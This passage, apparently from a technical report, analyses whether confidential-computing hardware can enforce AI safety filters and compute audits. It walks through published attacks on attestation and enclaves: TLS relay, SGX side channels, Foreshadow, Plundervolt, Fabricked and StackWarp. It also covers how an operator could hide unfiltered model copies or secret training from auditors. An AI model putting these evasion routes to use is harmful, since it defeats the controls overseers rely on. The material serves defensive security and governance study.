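One high-severity finding was that the phone did not contribute a random number to the attestation report, so an attacker who broke into a virtual machine once could keep its report and key and impersonate it from then on. Meta fixed this by adding the random number that the phone already sends when it opens a TLS connection. However, a random number alone doesn't stop someone from relaying a new report.

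Imagine an attacker inside Meta's network, between the gateway and the virtual machine, and a report that contains only the measurement and the phone's random number:

1. The phone starts a connection and sends the random number 7305. It reaches the attacker's computer.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the genuine virtual machine and sends it 7305 too.
3. The virtual machine returns a fresh, valid report that contains 7305.
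4. The attacker forwards the report to the phone as part of the first connection.
5. The phone finds the right measurement and the right number, and encrypts the messages with a key that it shares with the attacker.

In this relay attack, the attacker reads the messages and passes them on to the virtual machine, even though the hardware works correctly throughout. The virtual machine still produces a good summary, so the user notices nothing.

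Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, led a study of whether designers could prevent it by putting something else in the report. An official at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, had asked for an exhaustive analysis, according to *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026). The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks.

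A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on a shared secret. They derive one key from it to protect the rest of the handshake and another to protect the data that follows. Tying the report to the data key would make it useless in any other connection, but the hardware must sign the report before that key exists. The key depends on the handshake's messages, including the certificate that carries the report.

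Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, give results for seven methods of tying the report to the connection. Four methods put a single value in the report: the phone's TLS random number, a separate random number for the attestation, the server's public key, or a value called an early exporter. The other three combined these values. The three methods that used the early exporter tied the report to the shared secret, the weakest of three levels, and the other four did not tie it to any level. None of the seven tied it to the handshake key or the data key, and none prevented relays. The researchers' own proposal tied the report to the handshake key. They suspect that no report sent during the handshake can do better without extra assumptions.

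The full paper, *Intra-handshake.fail*, was accepted at ESORICS 2026, a European security conference. The flaw was listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-33697 on March 26, 2026, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, after an advisory from Cocos AI, one of the affected projects. Sardar and colleagues also list Meta's service as vulnerable. Their timeline includes acknowledgements from three software makers, but no reply from Meta.

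WhatsApp's exposure to the relay described above depends on whether Meta's fix kept a hash of the server's public key in the report. Sardar and colleagues classify Meta's method as using only the phone's random number, which would allow the relay. But Hess and colleagues say the report contained the hash before the fix. If Meta kept it when adding the random number, the attacker would also need the server's private key to complete the connection with the phone.

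*TEE Anchor* (2026) makes this argument for any design that puts the server's certificate in the report. It assumes that only a physical attack could extract the private key. The WhatsApp audit gives reason to doubt this, because a host could have used the flaw in the hardware tables to steal keys with software alone. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a relay attack on real WhatsApp users, and Sardar and colleagues say they took no data from any real system.

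A cleaner solution is to finish the handshake first and then request the report, which can now include a value from the finished connection. The phone has to hold back its messages until it has verified the report. Sardar has a stake in this approach because he helped write an IETF draft that uses it, but Trail of Bits also recommends it. An IETF working group called SEAT is developing the standard. A competing draft that put the report inside the handshake was withdrawn by its authors in July 2026. Sardar and colleagues say that two newer drafts, which combine both approaches, are still vulnerable during the handshake and add needless complexity.

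Existing services may not have to wait for the standard. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, propose attesting that the server's temporary key for a connection came from inside the protected machine. Their system blocks outgoing traffic until that check succeeds, and it needs no changes to the application or its TLS software.

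### A safety filter that nobody can skip

Private Processing uses attestation to keep Meta from reading messages. Gloria Z argues that the same machinery could force every request through a safety filter while keeping users' conversations private.

A company whose model could help someone make a pathogen would normally enforce a ban on such requests by scanning its users' conversations, and it might store them as well. In Gloria Z's scheme, the code inside the TEE passes every prompt and answer through a classifier and sends anything suspicious to another private system, which decides what to do under published rules. An auditor reviews the code and then requests attestations much as a user's phone does, without seeing any conversations. The service could also enforce an age limit by accepting a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that someone is over 18 without revealing who they are.

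The best argument for this plan is that companies are already building most of it, because customers want privacy. Regulators would only need to add requirements to a system that every user's app already verifies. Private Processing already sends each summary through the Output Guard, a quality check in its own TEE, and replacing that check with a safety filter would be a modest change to the design. A purely cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer would avoid trusting the hardware, but Gloria Z notes that it slows the model down by several orders of magnitude.

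The audit's lessons would apply to the filter too. The measurement would have to cover the filter's blocking threshold, prompts and model weights. Meta shows private files such as model weights only to outside reviewers who sign confidentiality agreements, so the public could not test such a filter.

Privacy would not be perfect either, because encryption hides the words of an answer but not its length, as Hess and colleagues point out. An engineer could train a model to write much longer answers whenever a prompt contained certain keywords, then look for those longer answers in the encrypted traffic. Meta judged this a low risk and left it unresolved. A safety filter could create a similar signal by accident, since a refusal is usually shorter than an answer. Padding every response to one of a few standard lengths would hide most of this signal but would require sending more data.

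### The second machine

The plan's main gap is that a host can start a second virtual machine beside the attested one and run an unfiltered copy of the model in it. The two machines are isolated from each other, so the filtered one cannot detect the second, and its attestation would still be accurate.

This hardly matters for Private Processing, because the phone checks the software on the user's behalf. If Meta starts a second machine with unapproved software, the phone won't send it messages. But someone who wants help with a pathogen would willingly connect to a machine without a filter. If the operator is willing too, neither of them has any reason to check the machine's software.

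The operator might also use the hidden machines to train a new model. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and an operator who hides 1% of them:

100 GPUs × 10<sup>15</sup> = 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds ≈ 116 days

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty on AI development sets its strict threshold at 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The calculation assumes the GPUs always run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the hidden run would take about 290 days. Either way, the auditor has little room for error. To be sure that nobody could secretly reach the threshold within a year at full speed, the auditor would have to account for all but about 32 of the 10,000 GPUs (0.3%).

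Requiring every chip to attest to approved software would help, but the auditor would still have to confirm that each chip's whole capacity went to that software. Gloria Z suggests several ways to look for capacity used for something else. An auditor could measure the building's electricity use and network traffic, since training and ordinary use have different patterns. The auditor could also rerun randomly chosen declared jobs to check whether they needed as much computing as the company reported.

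Another test gives a GPU very little time to complete a calculation that requires the declared model's weights. A GPU with a different model in memory would have to load the declared one first and would answer too late. A cheating operator would have to fool all these tests at once. But some of the measurements, including the performance counters that confidential GPUs are supposed to switch off, can leak private data.

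Gloria Z lists this among the problems with no settled design, and the commercial demand that led to Private Processing is unlikely to produce one. WhatsApp users care about the machine that processes their messages, so Meta gains little from proving what its other machines are doing.

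## Intel SGX: side channels and stolen keys

Private Processing exists to keep messages secret, so a leak from its hardware defeats its purpose. A safety check needs much less secrecy. The robot arm's limit of 10 centimetres per second can be public, because reading the number does not let a host make the arm go faster. Attacks that only read an enclave's memory may therefore seem less of a concern for a safety check.

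Using only software, researchers have extracted from Intel's SGX all three kinds of key that a safety check relies on. With the key that signs commands, an attacker can approve a speed of 2 metres per second, and the motor drive will carry out the command. With the machine's attestation key, an attacker can sign a report that the approved check is running when it isn't. With a sealing key, the host can open the check's stored settings, raise the limit and seal the file again. None of these attacks changes the check's code.

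### How a routine gives away its key

Suppose the speed check signs commands with a routine that works through a secret key one bit at a time, executing five instructions for a 1 and two for a 0. *AEX-NStep* (Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues, 2025) uses these instruction counts in an example. Real keys have hundreds of bits, but if this one is 1011, the routine executes 5 + 2 + 5 + 5 = 17 instructions.

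Someone who can time only the whole routine learns how many 1s the key contains. If there are *a* of them,

5*a* + 2(4 − *a*) = 17, so *a* = 3

That leaves four possible keys out of sixteen. To find the order of the bits, the observer has to see where the work on each one begins and ends. In the example, the routine calls a helper function before and after each bit, and the helper is on a different page of memory. The operating system can detect each visit to that page and count the instructions in between:

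| Bit | Instructions between visits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 5 | 1 |
| Fourth | 5 | 1 |

The observer now has the key without having read any of the enclave's memory. If the extra instructions for a 1 were on their own page, the observer would not need to count, because the order of page visits would show the bits directly.

Real signature schemes can fail from smaller leaks. In ECDSA, the signer picks a new random number *k* for every signature and computes

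*s* = *k*<sup>−1</sup>(*h* + *r* *d*) mod *n*

Here *d* is the private key, *h* is the hash of the command, *r* and *s* form the published signature, and *n* is a public constant. Rearranged, this gives

*d* = *r*<sup>−1</sup>(*s* *k* − *h*) mod *n*

Everything on the right except *k* is public, so anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can calculate the private key. A few bits of *k* from each of many signatures are often enough too, though the calculation is harder.

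### Why the host sees so much

An attacker on an ordinary cloud server might rent a virtual machine next to the victim's and take noisy measurements. An attacker who controls the operating system could get far better measurements, but *Limitations of traditional side-channel attacks* points out that they would generally not need them, because the operating system can read the victim's data directly.

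SGX stops the operating system from reading the enclave's memory directly, but leaves it most of its other powers. The operating system still decides when the enclave runs and on which processor core, and manages the enclave's memory. It can mark a page of memory as off limits, so that the enclave stops with a fault whenever it tries to access that page. It can also slow the enclave down by turning off the processor's caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data. With a research tool called SGX-Step, an attacker can interrupt an enclave after each instruction, and so count instructions by counting interrupts.

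The usual defence is constant-time code, which executes the same instructions and visits the same memory addresses whatever the secret is. The signing routine could compute the result for a 1, *x*, and the result for a 0, *y*, every time, and then select one with arithmetic:

result = *b* × *x* + (1 − *b*) × *y*

where *b* is the bit. The observer now counts the same number of instructions four times and learns nothing. The routine does some wasted work, which hardly matters for a signature. A more awkward problem is that compilers, which translate source code into instructions, can put the differences back. Dutly and colleagues note that this happens even when developers have tried to balance their code. Constant-time code also doesn't hide repeated values in encrypted memory, and it assumes that the processor itself keeps the data inside the enclave.

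### Foreshadow: reading what the processor discards

That assumption failed in 2018. Modern processors save time by working ahead, which is called speculative execution. While a processor is still checking whether a program may read some data, it can carry out the next instructions, and it discards the results if the read isn't allowed. The discarded work can still leave traces in the cache.

In outline, the attack goes like this:

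1. The attacker gets the enclave's data into the cache, which holds it unencrypted.
2. The attacker's program tries to read one byte of it. Suppose the byte is 11, or 1011 in binary.
3. Before the processor refuses, it works ahead and uses the byte to fetch entry 11 from a table of 256 entries that belongs to the attacker.
4. The processor refuses the read and discards the byte, but entry 11 is now in the cache.
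5. The attacker times a read of every entry. Entry 11 arrives fastest.

*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that could read an enclave's entire memory. Among its targets was the Quoting Enclave, the Intel program that signs attestation reports. With that enclave's key, the researchers produced valid reports for code that they fully controlled and ran outside SGX. The attack worked even if the victim's code had no mistakes and the enclave was not running, so constant-time code was no protection.

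Intel's attestation scheme made the theft worse. To protect users' privacy, it let a processor sign reports as a member of a large group without revealing which processor had signed. Someone with a single stolen key could therefore impersonate any machine in the group. Anjuna, a company that sells software for SGX, quotes the researchers on its blog as stressing that they had exploited a bug in the implementation, not SGX's design. That distinction matters less to people relying on current processors than to those building the next ones.

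### SGAxe: the same key, after the fixes

Intel responded to Foreshadow and related attacks with new processor designs and with microcode, the updatable code inside a processor. Some of the patches overwrote the internal buffers that had leaked data. In *SGAxe* (2020), van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated machine that Intel's server had rated as trusted.

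They used an attack called CacheOut, which pushes data out of the cache and into one of those buffers after the patch has wiped it. They paused the Quoting Enclave while its sealing key was in memory. Then they repeatedly moved the page holding the key out of memory and back in, which forced the processor to decrypt it and leave a readable copy in the cache.

On average, the attack recovered 148.6 of the 176 target bytes. The encryption method, AES, expands each key into a series of related keys, and the relations between them showed which bytes were wrong. A laptop corrected the errors within seconds. The operating system already had the attestation key in sealed form, so the attackers needed only the sealing key to open it.

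Van Schaik and colleagues demonstrated the result by signing a report for an imaginary enclave. They replaced the measurement with the words "This enclave should not be trusted" and filled the data field with "Mary had a little lamb". Intel's server replied that the report was OK.

They also worked out how an attacker could use such a key against Signal, a messaging app that had designed an enclave to limit guesses at a user's password. This limit is a safety check because the enclave must approve each guess. Several copies of the enclave on different servers jointly track the number of guesses, and each accepts another copy only after attestation. An attacker with a stolen key could add a false copy, which could take control of the group and send users false information. The researchers did not attack Signal's servers, but the example resembles the robot's case because the other enclaves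 would still be running the approved code.

### Plundervolt: making the check miscalculate

Foreshadow and CacheOut only read data. A year before SGAxe, in 2019, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, in *Plundervolt*, made enclaves compute wrong answers.

Processors lower their voltage when they can, to save power and stay cool. Each clock speed needs a minimum voltage, below which some circuits give wrong results. Intel's Core processors had an undocumented setting that let the operating system lower the voltage in steps of about a millivolt. Murdock and colleagues lowered it by 100 to 260 millivolts just before an enclave started a calculation, and restored it afterwards. Some multiplications came out wrong, and in one test the same single bit flipped every time. The error occurred inside the processor, before the result reached memory, so SGX encrypted and protected the wrong number.

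Suppose a sensor sends the speed check 30 pulses per second, each standing for 4 millimetres of movement. The check multiplies the two numbers and gets 120 millimetres per second, which is over the limit of 100. In binary, 120 is 1111000. If the first bit flips, the result becomes 0111000, which is 56, and the check approves it. These numbers are invented, and a real attacker could not freely choose which bit flips. Murdock and colleagues failed to cause errors in additions, subtractions and other simple operations, so a check that only compared two numbers would probably have been safe.

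Wrong answers can also reveal keys. RSA signing software often does its calculation in two halves, one for each of the secret primes *p* and *q*, whose product *N* is public. Suppose the low voltage spoils only the half for *p*. The faulty signature *s*′ on an encoded message *m* then gives away the other prime:

*q* = gcd(*s*′<sup>*e*</sup> − *m*, *N*)

Here *e* is part of the public key and gcd is the greatest common divisor, which a computer can calculate almost instantly. Murdock and colleagues recovered complete RSA and AES keys from enclaves with negligible computation.

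The attacker needs control of the operating system, but not physical access. Finding the right voltage takes trial and error, because too small a drop does nothing and too large a drop crashes the machine. An attacker who controls the host can keep trying after each crash.

### Replacing keys after a leak

Patching a leak does not secure keys that someone has already copied. After a serious flaw, Intel therefore carries out a trusted computing base (TCB) recovery, in which it gives the repaired component a higher security version number and issues new certificates for patched machines. The processor's keys change with the version number. Attestation shows the machine's patch level, which a verifier compares with Intel's signed list of current patch levels.

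For the robot, this means a thief can still sign reports with the old key, but the safety office can refuse them because they come from an outdated patch level. The scheme fails if someone obtains the secret from which the processor derives all its versioned keys. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained this secret from an older AMD server chip using only software.

Attestation can also cover some of the machine's settings. To address Plundervolt, Intel added a warning for machines whose voltage setting is unlocked. Another warning applies to some machines with hyper-threading, which lets two programs share a processor core and makes it easier for one to observe the other. Intel's data cannot show whether an enclave's developers added the protections Intel recommends for their code. The verifier has to establish that separately, by knowing which code the measurement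 corresponds to.

### Late patches and lenient verifiers

*How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a study of how well these updates work in practice, looked at six major SGX flaws and found that computer makers took almost two months to release their patches. Some took much longer, and some products never got one.

The researchers then tested two real systems. One was Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps transactions private by giving every participant's enclave the same master key. On August 9, 2022, other researchers had published a flaw that exposed enclaves' keys. To give people time to update, Intel did not plan to enforce the fix through attestation until March 2023. In the meantime, the team bought a cheap vulnerable PC, joined the network by following its ordinary instructions, and extracted the master key, which could decrypt every private transaction since the network began.

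Secret Network stopped new registrations three days after the researchers told its developers, and Intel brought part of its enforcement forward to November 2022. Neither step could make the old transactions private again, and nobody can rule out that someone else had already taken the key. A safety check is easier to repair after a key theft, because a new command-signing key makes the stolen one useless for future commands. But the thief can still move the arm until someone replaces the key in every motor drive.

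The other system was PowerDVD, a program that plays Blu-ray discs. Its maker accepted machines that attestation correctly reported as out of date, because it couldn't reasonably expect people to update their computer's firmware before watching a film. The researchers used Foreshadow, by then four years old, to steal an attestation key from an unpatched machine, and the company's service sent them the disc keys.

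Intel's default settings now allow an even longer delay than the one that exposed Secret Network. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, a verifier can request the newest list of patch levels as soon as Intel publishes it, but otherwise it gets the list from 12 months earlier. Intel published fixes for TDX on February 10, 2026, but a verifier with default settings will treat machines without them as up to date until February 10, 2027. Fortanix, a data security company, reports that several versions of Intel's list are valid at once, and that until recently a verifier that relied only on Intel's root certificate couldn't tell them apart.

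Intel delays enforcement because sudden enforcement could cut off a large share of a service's users. If robot arms fail closed, it could stop every unpatched arm on the day of an announcement. The safety office will be tempted to be lenient, and probably should be briefly, but it should set the limit before an emergency. It could ask for the newest list and allow a grace period of, say, two weeks. Intel's verification software supports custom grace periods.

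Old machines are a harder case. Once a processor reaches the end of its servicing lifetime, Intel no longer assesses it for flaws, and a verifier that uses the newest list will not get a positive result for it. Intel may offer extended updates for a fee before that point. A data centre that replaces its servers every few years can manage this limit, but a factory may want to keep a robot arm for twenty years.

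### Attacks since 2025

SGX is now available mainly on servers. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) notes that Intel has deprecated it in recent desktop processors. The designer of a new robot arm therefore could not count on an ordinary desktop chip supporting it. Intel's current guidance covers a newer form of attestation in which certificates belong to individual processors. A stolen key can now be traced to one processor among millions, but it can still fool a verifier that accepts any genuine Intel chip.

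Intel also tried to stop attackers from stepping through enclaves one instruction at a time. Its defence, AEX-Notify, runs a short piece of code whenever an interrupted enclave resumes, loading what the next instruction needs so that it finishes too quickly for an interrupt to hit it reliably. Dutly and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, showed that an attacker doesn't need to hit every instruction. They slowed the enclave by disabling caches, ignored the interrupts that landed in the protective code, and averaged their counts over many runs. In one test they still stepped over single instructions 45% of the time. They also extracted an ECDSA private key from an enclave with AEX-Notify switched on, using a related method that works even when secrets change at every run. Their attacks use hyper-threading, so turning it off should block the published versions.

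TDX, Intel's technology for whole virtual machines, has its own defences against stepping, which researchers have also bypassed. *TDXploit*, presented in 2025, recovered an AES key after watching 8,986 encryptions, and the secret behind one-time login codes after a single run. The AES software in that test looked up values at addresses that depended on the key, which constant-time code avoids. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes a flaw that could let a malicious virtual machine, without controlling the host, make the trusted TDX module speculatively process the wrong data and leak the module's memory one bit at a time.

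Prompts to language models can leak as well. Ordinary software on the main processor first splits a prompt into tokens by looking up each piece of text in a table. In *TDXRay* (2026), Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues acted as a hostile host and blocked access to the memory pages that hold this table. Each time the virtual machine tried to access one of these pages, it stopped, and they could see which page it was and which parts of it were in the cache. From a single run, they reconstructed prompts to Meta's Llama 3.2 with an average similarity of 91.5% to the original, and prompts to Google's Gemma 3 with 94.2%. A TEE on the graphics processor doesn't prevent this, because the leak happens before the text reaches that processor.

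For a safety filter inside such a machine, this would expose what users write, but the host could not use it to change the filter's verdict. Side channels are a greater risk to a filter whose rules are secret. *TrEEStealer* (2026) describes side channels that let an attacker copy decision trees, a simple kind of machine-learning model, out of enclaves. The attacker can then test harmful content on the copy until some gets through, as a dishonest developer can with the public filters in proof-of-guardrail.

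AMD's processors have similar problems. *SNPeek* (2026) demonstrates side-channel attacks on privacy applications in SEV-SNP virtual machines. AMD has made several specific attacks harder, but it leaves side channels outside its threat model and does not claim to have eliminated the risk.

### Whose job is it to stop the leaks?

Intel has long put much of the responsibility on programmers. Van Schaik and colleagues quote its statement that "preventing side channel attacks is a matter for the enclave developer". In *TDXRay* (2026), its April response to the attack of that name, Intel also wrote that software inside the TEE can prevent this type of attack if developers follow Intel's guidance.

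Van Schaik and colleagues respond that CacheOut steals data from an idle enclave, and no programmer can write code that protects itself while it isn't running. Only Intel could fix the flaws behind CacheOut and Foreshadow. Hornetz and colleagues object that developers lack good general tools for finding leaks, let alone removing them. They wrote a tokenizer whose memory accesses don't depend on the text, and its slowdown was acceptable. This supports Intel's claim that software can solve the problem, although it took specialists to do it for one component. Hornetz and colleagues also propose changing the hardware so that a host's attempt to read a protected address would no longer reveal whether the virtual machine had used it.

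Intel's position is reasonable for something like the speed check. Its signing routine is short, and its developers can use an established constant-time library and inspect the compiled instructions. The position is much less reasonable for a filter built on a language model, which relies on a large amount of ordinary software written without side channels in mind. A designer who needs such a filter can at least keep the signing key in a separate small enclave that only signs approved commands. A leak from the filter would then expose users' words but not the key, unless the processor had a flaw like Foreshadow.

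## AMD SEV-SNP: attacks that need only software

Most of the attacks on SGX read an enclave's secrets. In 2025 researchers reported to AMD at least four ways to change what happens inside a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, all without touching the hardware. Such tampering is worse for a safety check than a leak, because an attacker who can write to the speed check's memory can raise the limit from 10 centimetres per second to 10 metres per second while the check is running, without stealing a key first.

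The flaws also matter for Governable AI, which excludes physical attacks and assumes that a trusted platform can then protect itself. SEV-SNP, one of the main platforms of this kind, could not protect itself against software on its own host until AMD patched these flaws. WhatsApp's Private Processing runs on SEV-SNP.

### The co-processor and the ownership table

An AMD server chip contains a small second processor, the Platform Security Processor, which starts before the main cores and runs firmware that AMD writes and signs. It creates protected virtual machines, measures their contents at launch and signs their attestation reports, so it is the root of trust for SEV-SNP.

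The co-processor also fills in the table that records who owns each page of memory. The table sits in the server's ordinary memory, so some of its entries cover the table itself and block the hypervisor from overwriting it. Until the co-processor has written those entries, the hypervisor can still change the table.

AMD's threat model classes both the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware as untrusted. The motherboard's maker supplies this firmware, which prepares the machine before the operating system starts, and large cloud companies often design their own boards. SEV-SNP does not verify the firmware. In *FABRICKED*, a 2026 paper from ETH Zurich, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde replaced part of the firmware on a test server, and SEV-SNP still switched on normally.

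This untrusted firmware nevertheless has a security-sensitive task. An AMD server chip consists of several pieces of silicon connected by a network called the Infinity Fabric. The network needs routing rules because some addresses lead to memory and others to devices such as a USB controller. The co-processor sets the routes to memory. The motherboard firmware sets the routes to devices because the motherboard's maker knows which components are on the board. The firmware should then signal the co-processor to lock the rules.

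### Fabricked: writes that never arrive

Fabricked takes advantage of the moment when the co-processor fills in the ownership table. In outline:

1. Malicious motherboard firmware never asks for the lock, so the hypervisor can still change the device routes after startup.
2. The hypervisor adds a route that sends the table's addresses to a device that doesn't exist.
3. The co-processor writes its entries, and the network discards them.
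4. The co-processor receives no error and reports that SEV-SNP is ready.
5. The hypervisor restores the old route. The table still contains whatever the hypervisor put there beforehand, including entries that let the hypervisor edit it.

The attack broke the assumption that a write to memory arrives in memory. The co-processor checked that the table's addresses belonged to memory and not to a device, but it used its own map, which did not include the new route. Schlüter and colleagues blame two faults. The co-processor never verified that the lock was on, and the network applied device routes to the co-processor's requests before it checked the routes to memory. The network does not do this with requests from the main cores. The researchers could not tell whether that difference was a hardware bug or intentional.

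With the table under their control, they could read and change a protected machine's memory. SEV-SNP has a debug mode that lets the host ask the co-processor to decrypt a virtual machine's memory or write to it. The attestation report shows whether this mode is on, so a careful customer would refuse to use a machine with it enabled. Fabricked turns it on after the customer has checked the report.

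The setting is a single bit on an encrypted page, so the attacker cannot simply write a 1. But overwriting the encrypted bytes scrambles the bit, and a scrambled bit comes out as 1 half the time. The expected number of attempts is

1 × ½ + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ⅛ + … = 2

In 1,006 experiments, Schlüter and colleagues needed 1.97 attempts on average to succeed, which took 1.59 milliseconds. The virtual machine cannot detect the failures, so the attacker can keep trying until one attempt works.

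They also forged attestations, succeeding every time. The co-processor measures a virtual machine once, at launch, and stores the result on the same encrypted page. For the robot arm, an attacker would start the approved speed check, copy its encrypted measurement, then start a doctored check and replace its measurement with the copy. The co-processor would then sign a report that the approved check is running. Both the chip and the signature would be genuine. A fresh random number would not help the safety office, because the co-processor would sign a new report for each request.

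The researchers tested one server from AMD's newest generation, Zen 5. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes some Zen 5 products as affected, but also lists fixes for the two previous generations.

### BREAKFAST: borrowing the co-processor's authority

Less than eight weeks after the Fabricked report, members of the same group told AMD about a second attack. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) exploits the same preference for device routes, but sends the co-processor's writes somewhere harmful instead of losing them.

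Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, in which someone without authority gets a program to misuse the authority it has. A bank clerk would have the same weakness if they kept customers out of the vault but carried in any sealed package a customer gave them.

The hypervisor is allowed to have the co-processor move data in and out of a virtual machine that runs in debug mode, and it can start such a machine itself. The co-processor checks that the addresses in the request belong to memory, but the hypervisor has mapped the controls of another component on the chip to one of those addresses, so the data goes there. The component accepts the data because the co-processor has the highest privilege on the chip. The chip ignored attempts by the main cores to change the same controls directly.

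Giersfeld and colleagues used this to switch off the checks that keep devices out of protected memory, then used an ordinary graphics card to tamper with that memory. They enabled debug mode in all 100,000 trials, in 3.2 milliseconds on average, and their forged attestations always worked. The attack succeeded on Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips. It requires control of the hypervisor but no modified motherboard firmware.

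Two assumptions failed here: that checking an address determines where a write to it will go, and that the co-processor could safely use its full authority for a request from untrusted software. Giersfeld and colleagues recommend that the co-processor drop its privileges for such requests, though this may require new hardware.

The group's third attack, *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), makes the co-processor ignore the main cores' caches, so it reads old values and the cores later overwrite what it has written. Separately, in October 2025, AMD published an advisory about another way for the host to write to the ownership table during setup, according to Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*.

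Four flaws around one co-processor in about a year suggest that researchers will find more. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, the ETH Zurich group's summary, traces Fabricked and BREAKFAST to a change in which components are trusted. In an ordinary server, the motherboard firmware and hypervisor are trusted, so letting them configure the network is reasonable. SEV-SNP treats both as hostile but still lets them control much of the network's configuration. The group argues that the network's settings interact in too many ways for anyone to test exhaustively or verify formally.

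### StackWarp: making the check skip a step

The ETH Zurich attacks go through the co-processor. StackWarp, which researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany disclosed in January 2026, interferes directly with the protected machine's code as it runs.

Programs keep temporary values in an area of memory called the stack, along with the address to return to when a function finishes. The stack pointer marks the current position. AMD's processors have a circuit that speeds up changes to this pointer, and an undocumented setting turns the circuit off. Two threads that share a core through hyperthreading also share this setting. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found in *StackWarp* that a hypervisor on one thread could flip the setting while a protected machine ran on the other, moving that machine's stack pointer by a chosen distance. They discovered this by systematically flipping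 processor settings and watching for wrong results in the machine on the other thread.

Suppose the speed check contains two functions, *check* and *get_limit*. *get_limit* returns 100, the limit in millimetres per second. *check* calls *get_limit*, compares the arm's speed with the result, and returns 1 to approve the command or 0 to refuse it. If the stack pointer moves just as *get_limit* finishes, the processor reads the wrong return address. It skips the comparison and goes straight back to the code that called *check*, and that code receives 100 as the result of the check. C treats any nonzero number as true, so the arm moves at whatever speed the planner requested.

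Zhang and colleagues used this method to get past the password check in OpenSSH, a standard program for logging in to servers. The function that looks up the stored password returned directly to the login code, which treated the result as confirmation that the password was correct. Seven of ten attempts worked, each within 8 seconds. No attempt crashed the machine, so an attacker could try again after a failure.

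StackWarp can also change stored values, so the speed check may remain vulnerable even if it accepts only one specific number as approval. The researchers made a Linux program treat an ordinary user as the administrator in 16 of 20 attempts. They also recovered an RSA private key from a single faulty signature, as in Plundervolt. These attacks don't require a bug in the victim's software, and constant-time code doesn't prevent them. AMD's shadow stack, which keeps a second copy of the notes on where to resume, would stop attacks that redirect the program but not those that change its data.

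This attack disproved the assumption that a setting on one thread cannot affect a protected machine on the other. CacheWarp, an earlier attack by an overlapping team, broke the guarantee that a virtual machine reading a private page gets the value it last wrote there. Zhang, Lü and colleagues (2024) discarded recent writes still in the processor's cache, so the virtual machine carried on with older values. If the speed check had just written "refused" over an earlier "approved", the arm could move on the old approval. AMD fixed CacheWarp with a microcode update for Zen 3, and Zen 4 does not have the flaw.

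StackWarp also has a microcode fix, and turning off hyperthreading blocks the attack completely. In a statement to The Hacker News (2026), Zhang advised operators to disable hyperthreading temporarily for virtual machines with particularly high integrity requirements, which would surely include those running safety checks. The attestation report shows whether a virtual machine's owner allowed hyperthreading, so a verifier can require that it was disallowed.

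AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw low on one version of the standard severity scale and medium on another. The scale gives lower scores to attacks that need administrator privileges. This makes sense for an ordinary server, but SEV-SNP is meant to keep out attackers who have those privileges. AMD's score also counts no loss of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with the recovered RSA key.

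### Intel TDX under review

Zhang and colleagues repeated their search on an Intel processor with TDX and found nothing like StackWarp. The ETH Zurich group could not test for Fabricked on TDX. Intel also verifies the motherboard firmware's settings, but the code it uses is closed and undocumented, whereas AMD has published much of its own. TDX may be better protected against such attacks, or researchers may just not have been able to look for them.

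Google's engineers had more access, and spent five months in 2025 examining TDX's trusted module with Intel's help. They concentrated on two new features, live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server, and the ability to run virtual machines inside a protected one. These features had added 34,862 lines of code to the module since version 1.0. The Air Force's panel wanted a reference monitor small enough for people to analyse completely, but the module is getting larger.

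*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* reports one flaw that let a hypervisor take over a protected machine completely and four that leaked the TDX module's memory. In *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, Intel's account of the review, Valamehr (2026) mentions another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements. Intel had patched all five vulnerabilities by the time the findings appeared on February 10, 2026, and Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers. Google Project Zero (2023) and Google Cloud had confirmed ten vulnerabilities in an earlier review of version 1.0.

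The later review also tested AI as a tool for finding flaws. The engineers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to analyse the code and NotebookLM to search the long specifications, alongside manual review and their own test software. Two conventional code-analysis programs had found little. Simon Johnson, a senior engineer at Intel, said the work showed that AI could help check complex products at scale, and Intel is considering how to use such methods.

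Attackers can also use AI models to find these flaws. Valamehr notes that the version Google examined was already public, and newer models have surpassed Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from 2025. Intel and AMD can still fix flaws before attackers exploit them if they search first and customers install the patches quickly. The 12-month delay in Intel's default attestation settings therefore looks more dangerous than it did when finding such flaws took months of expert work.

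Google's reviewers also proposed letting a host switch off features it doesn't use, in a way that attestation can confirm, according to CRN. This would suit a safety check. The robot arm's speed check, for example, has no reason to move to another server while running, so it could do without the live migration code and any flaws in it.

### Patched, but who can tell?

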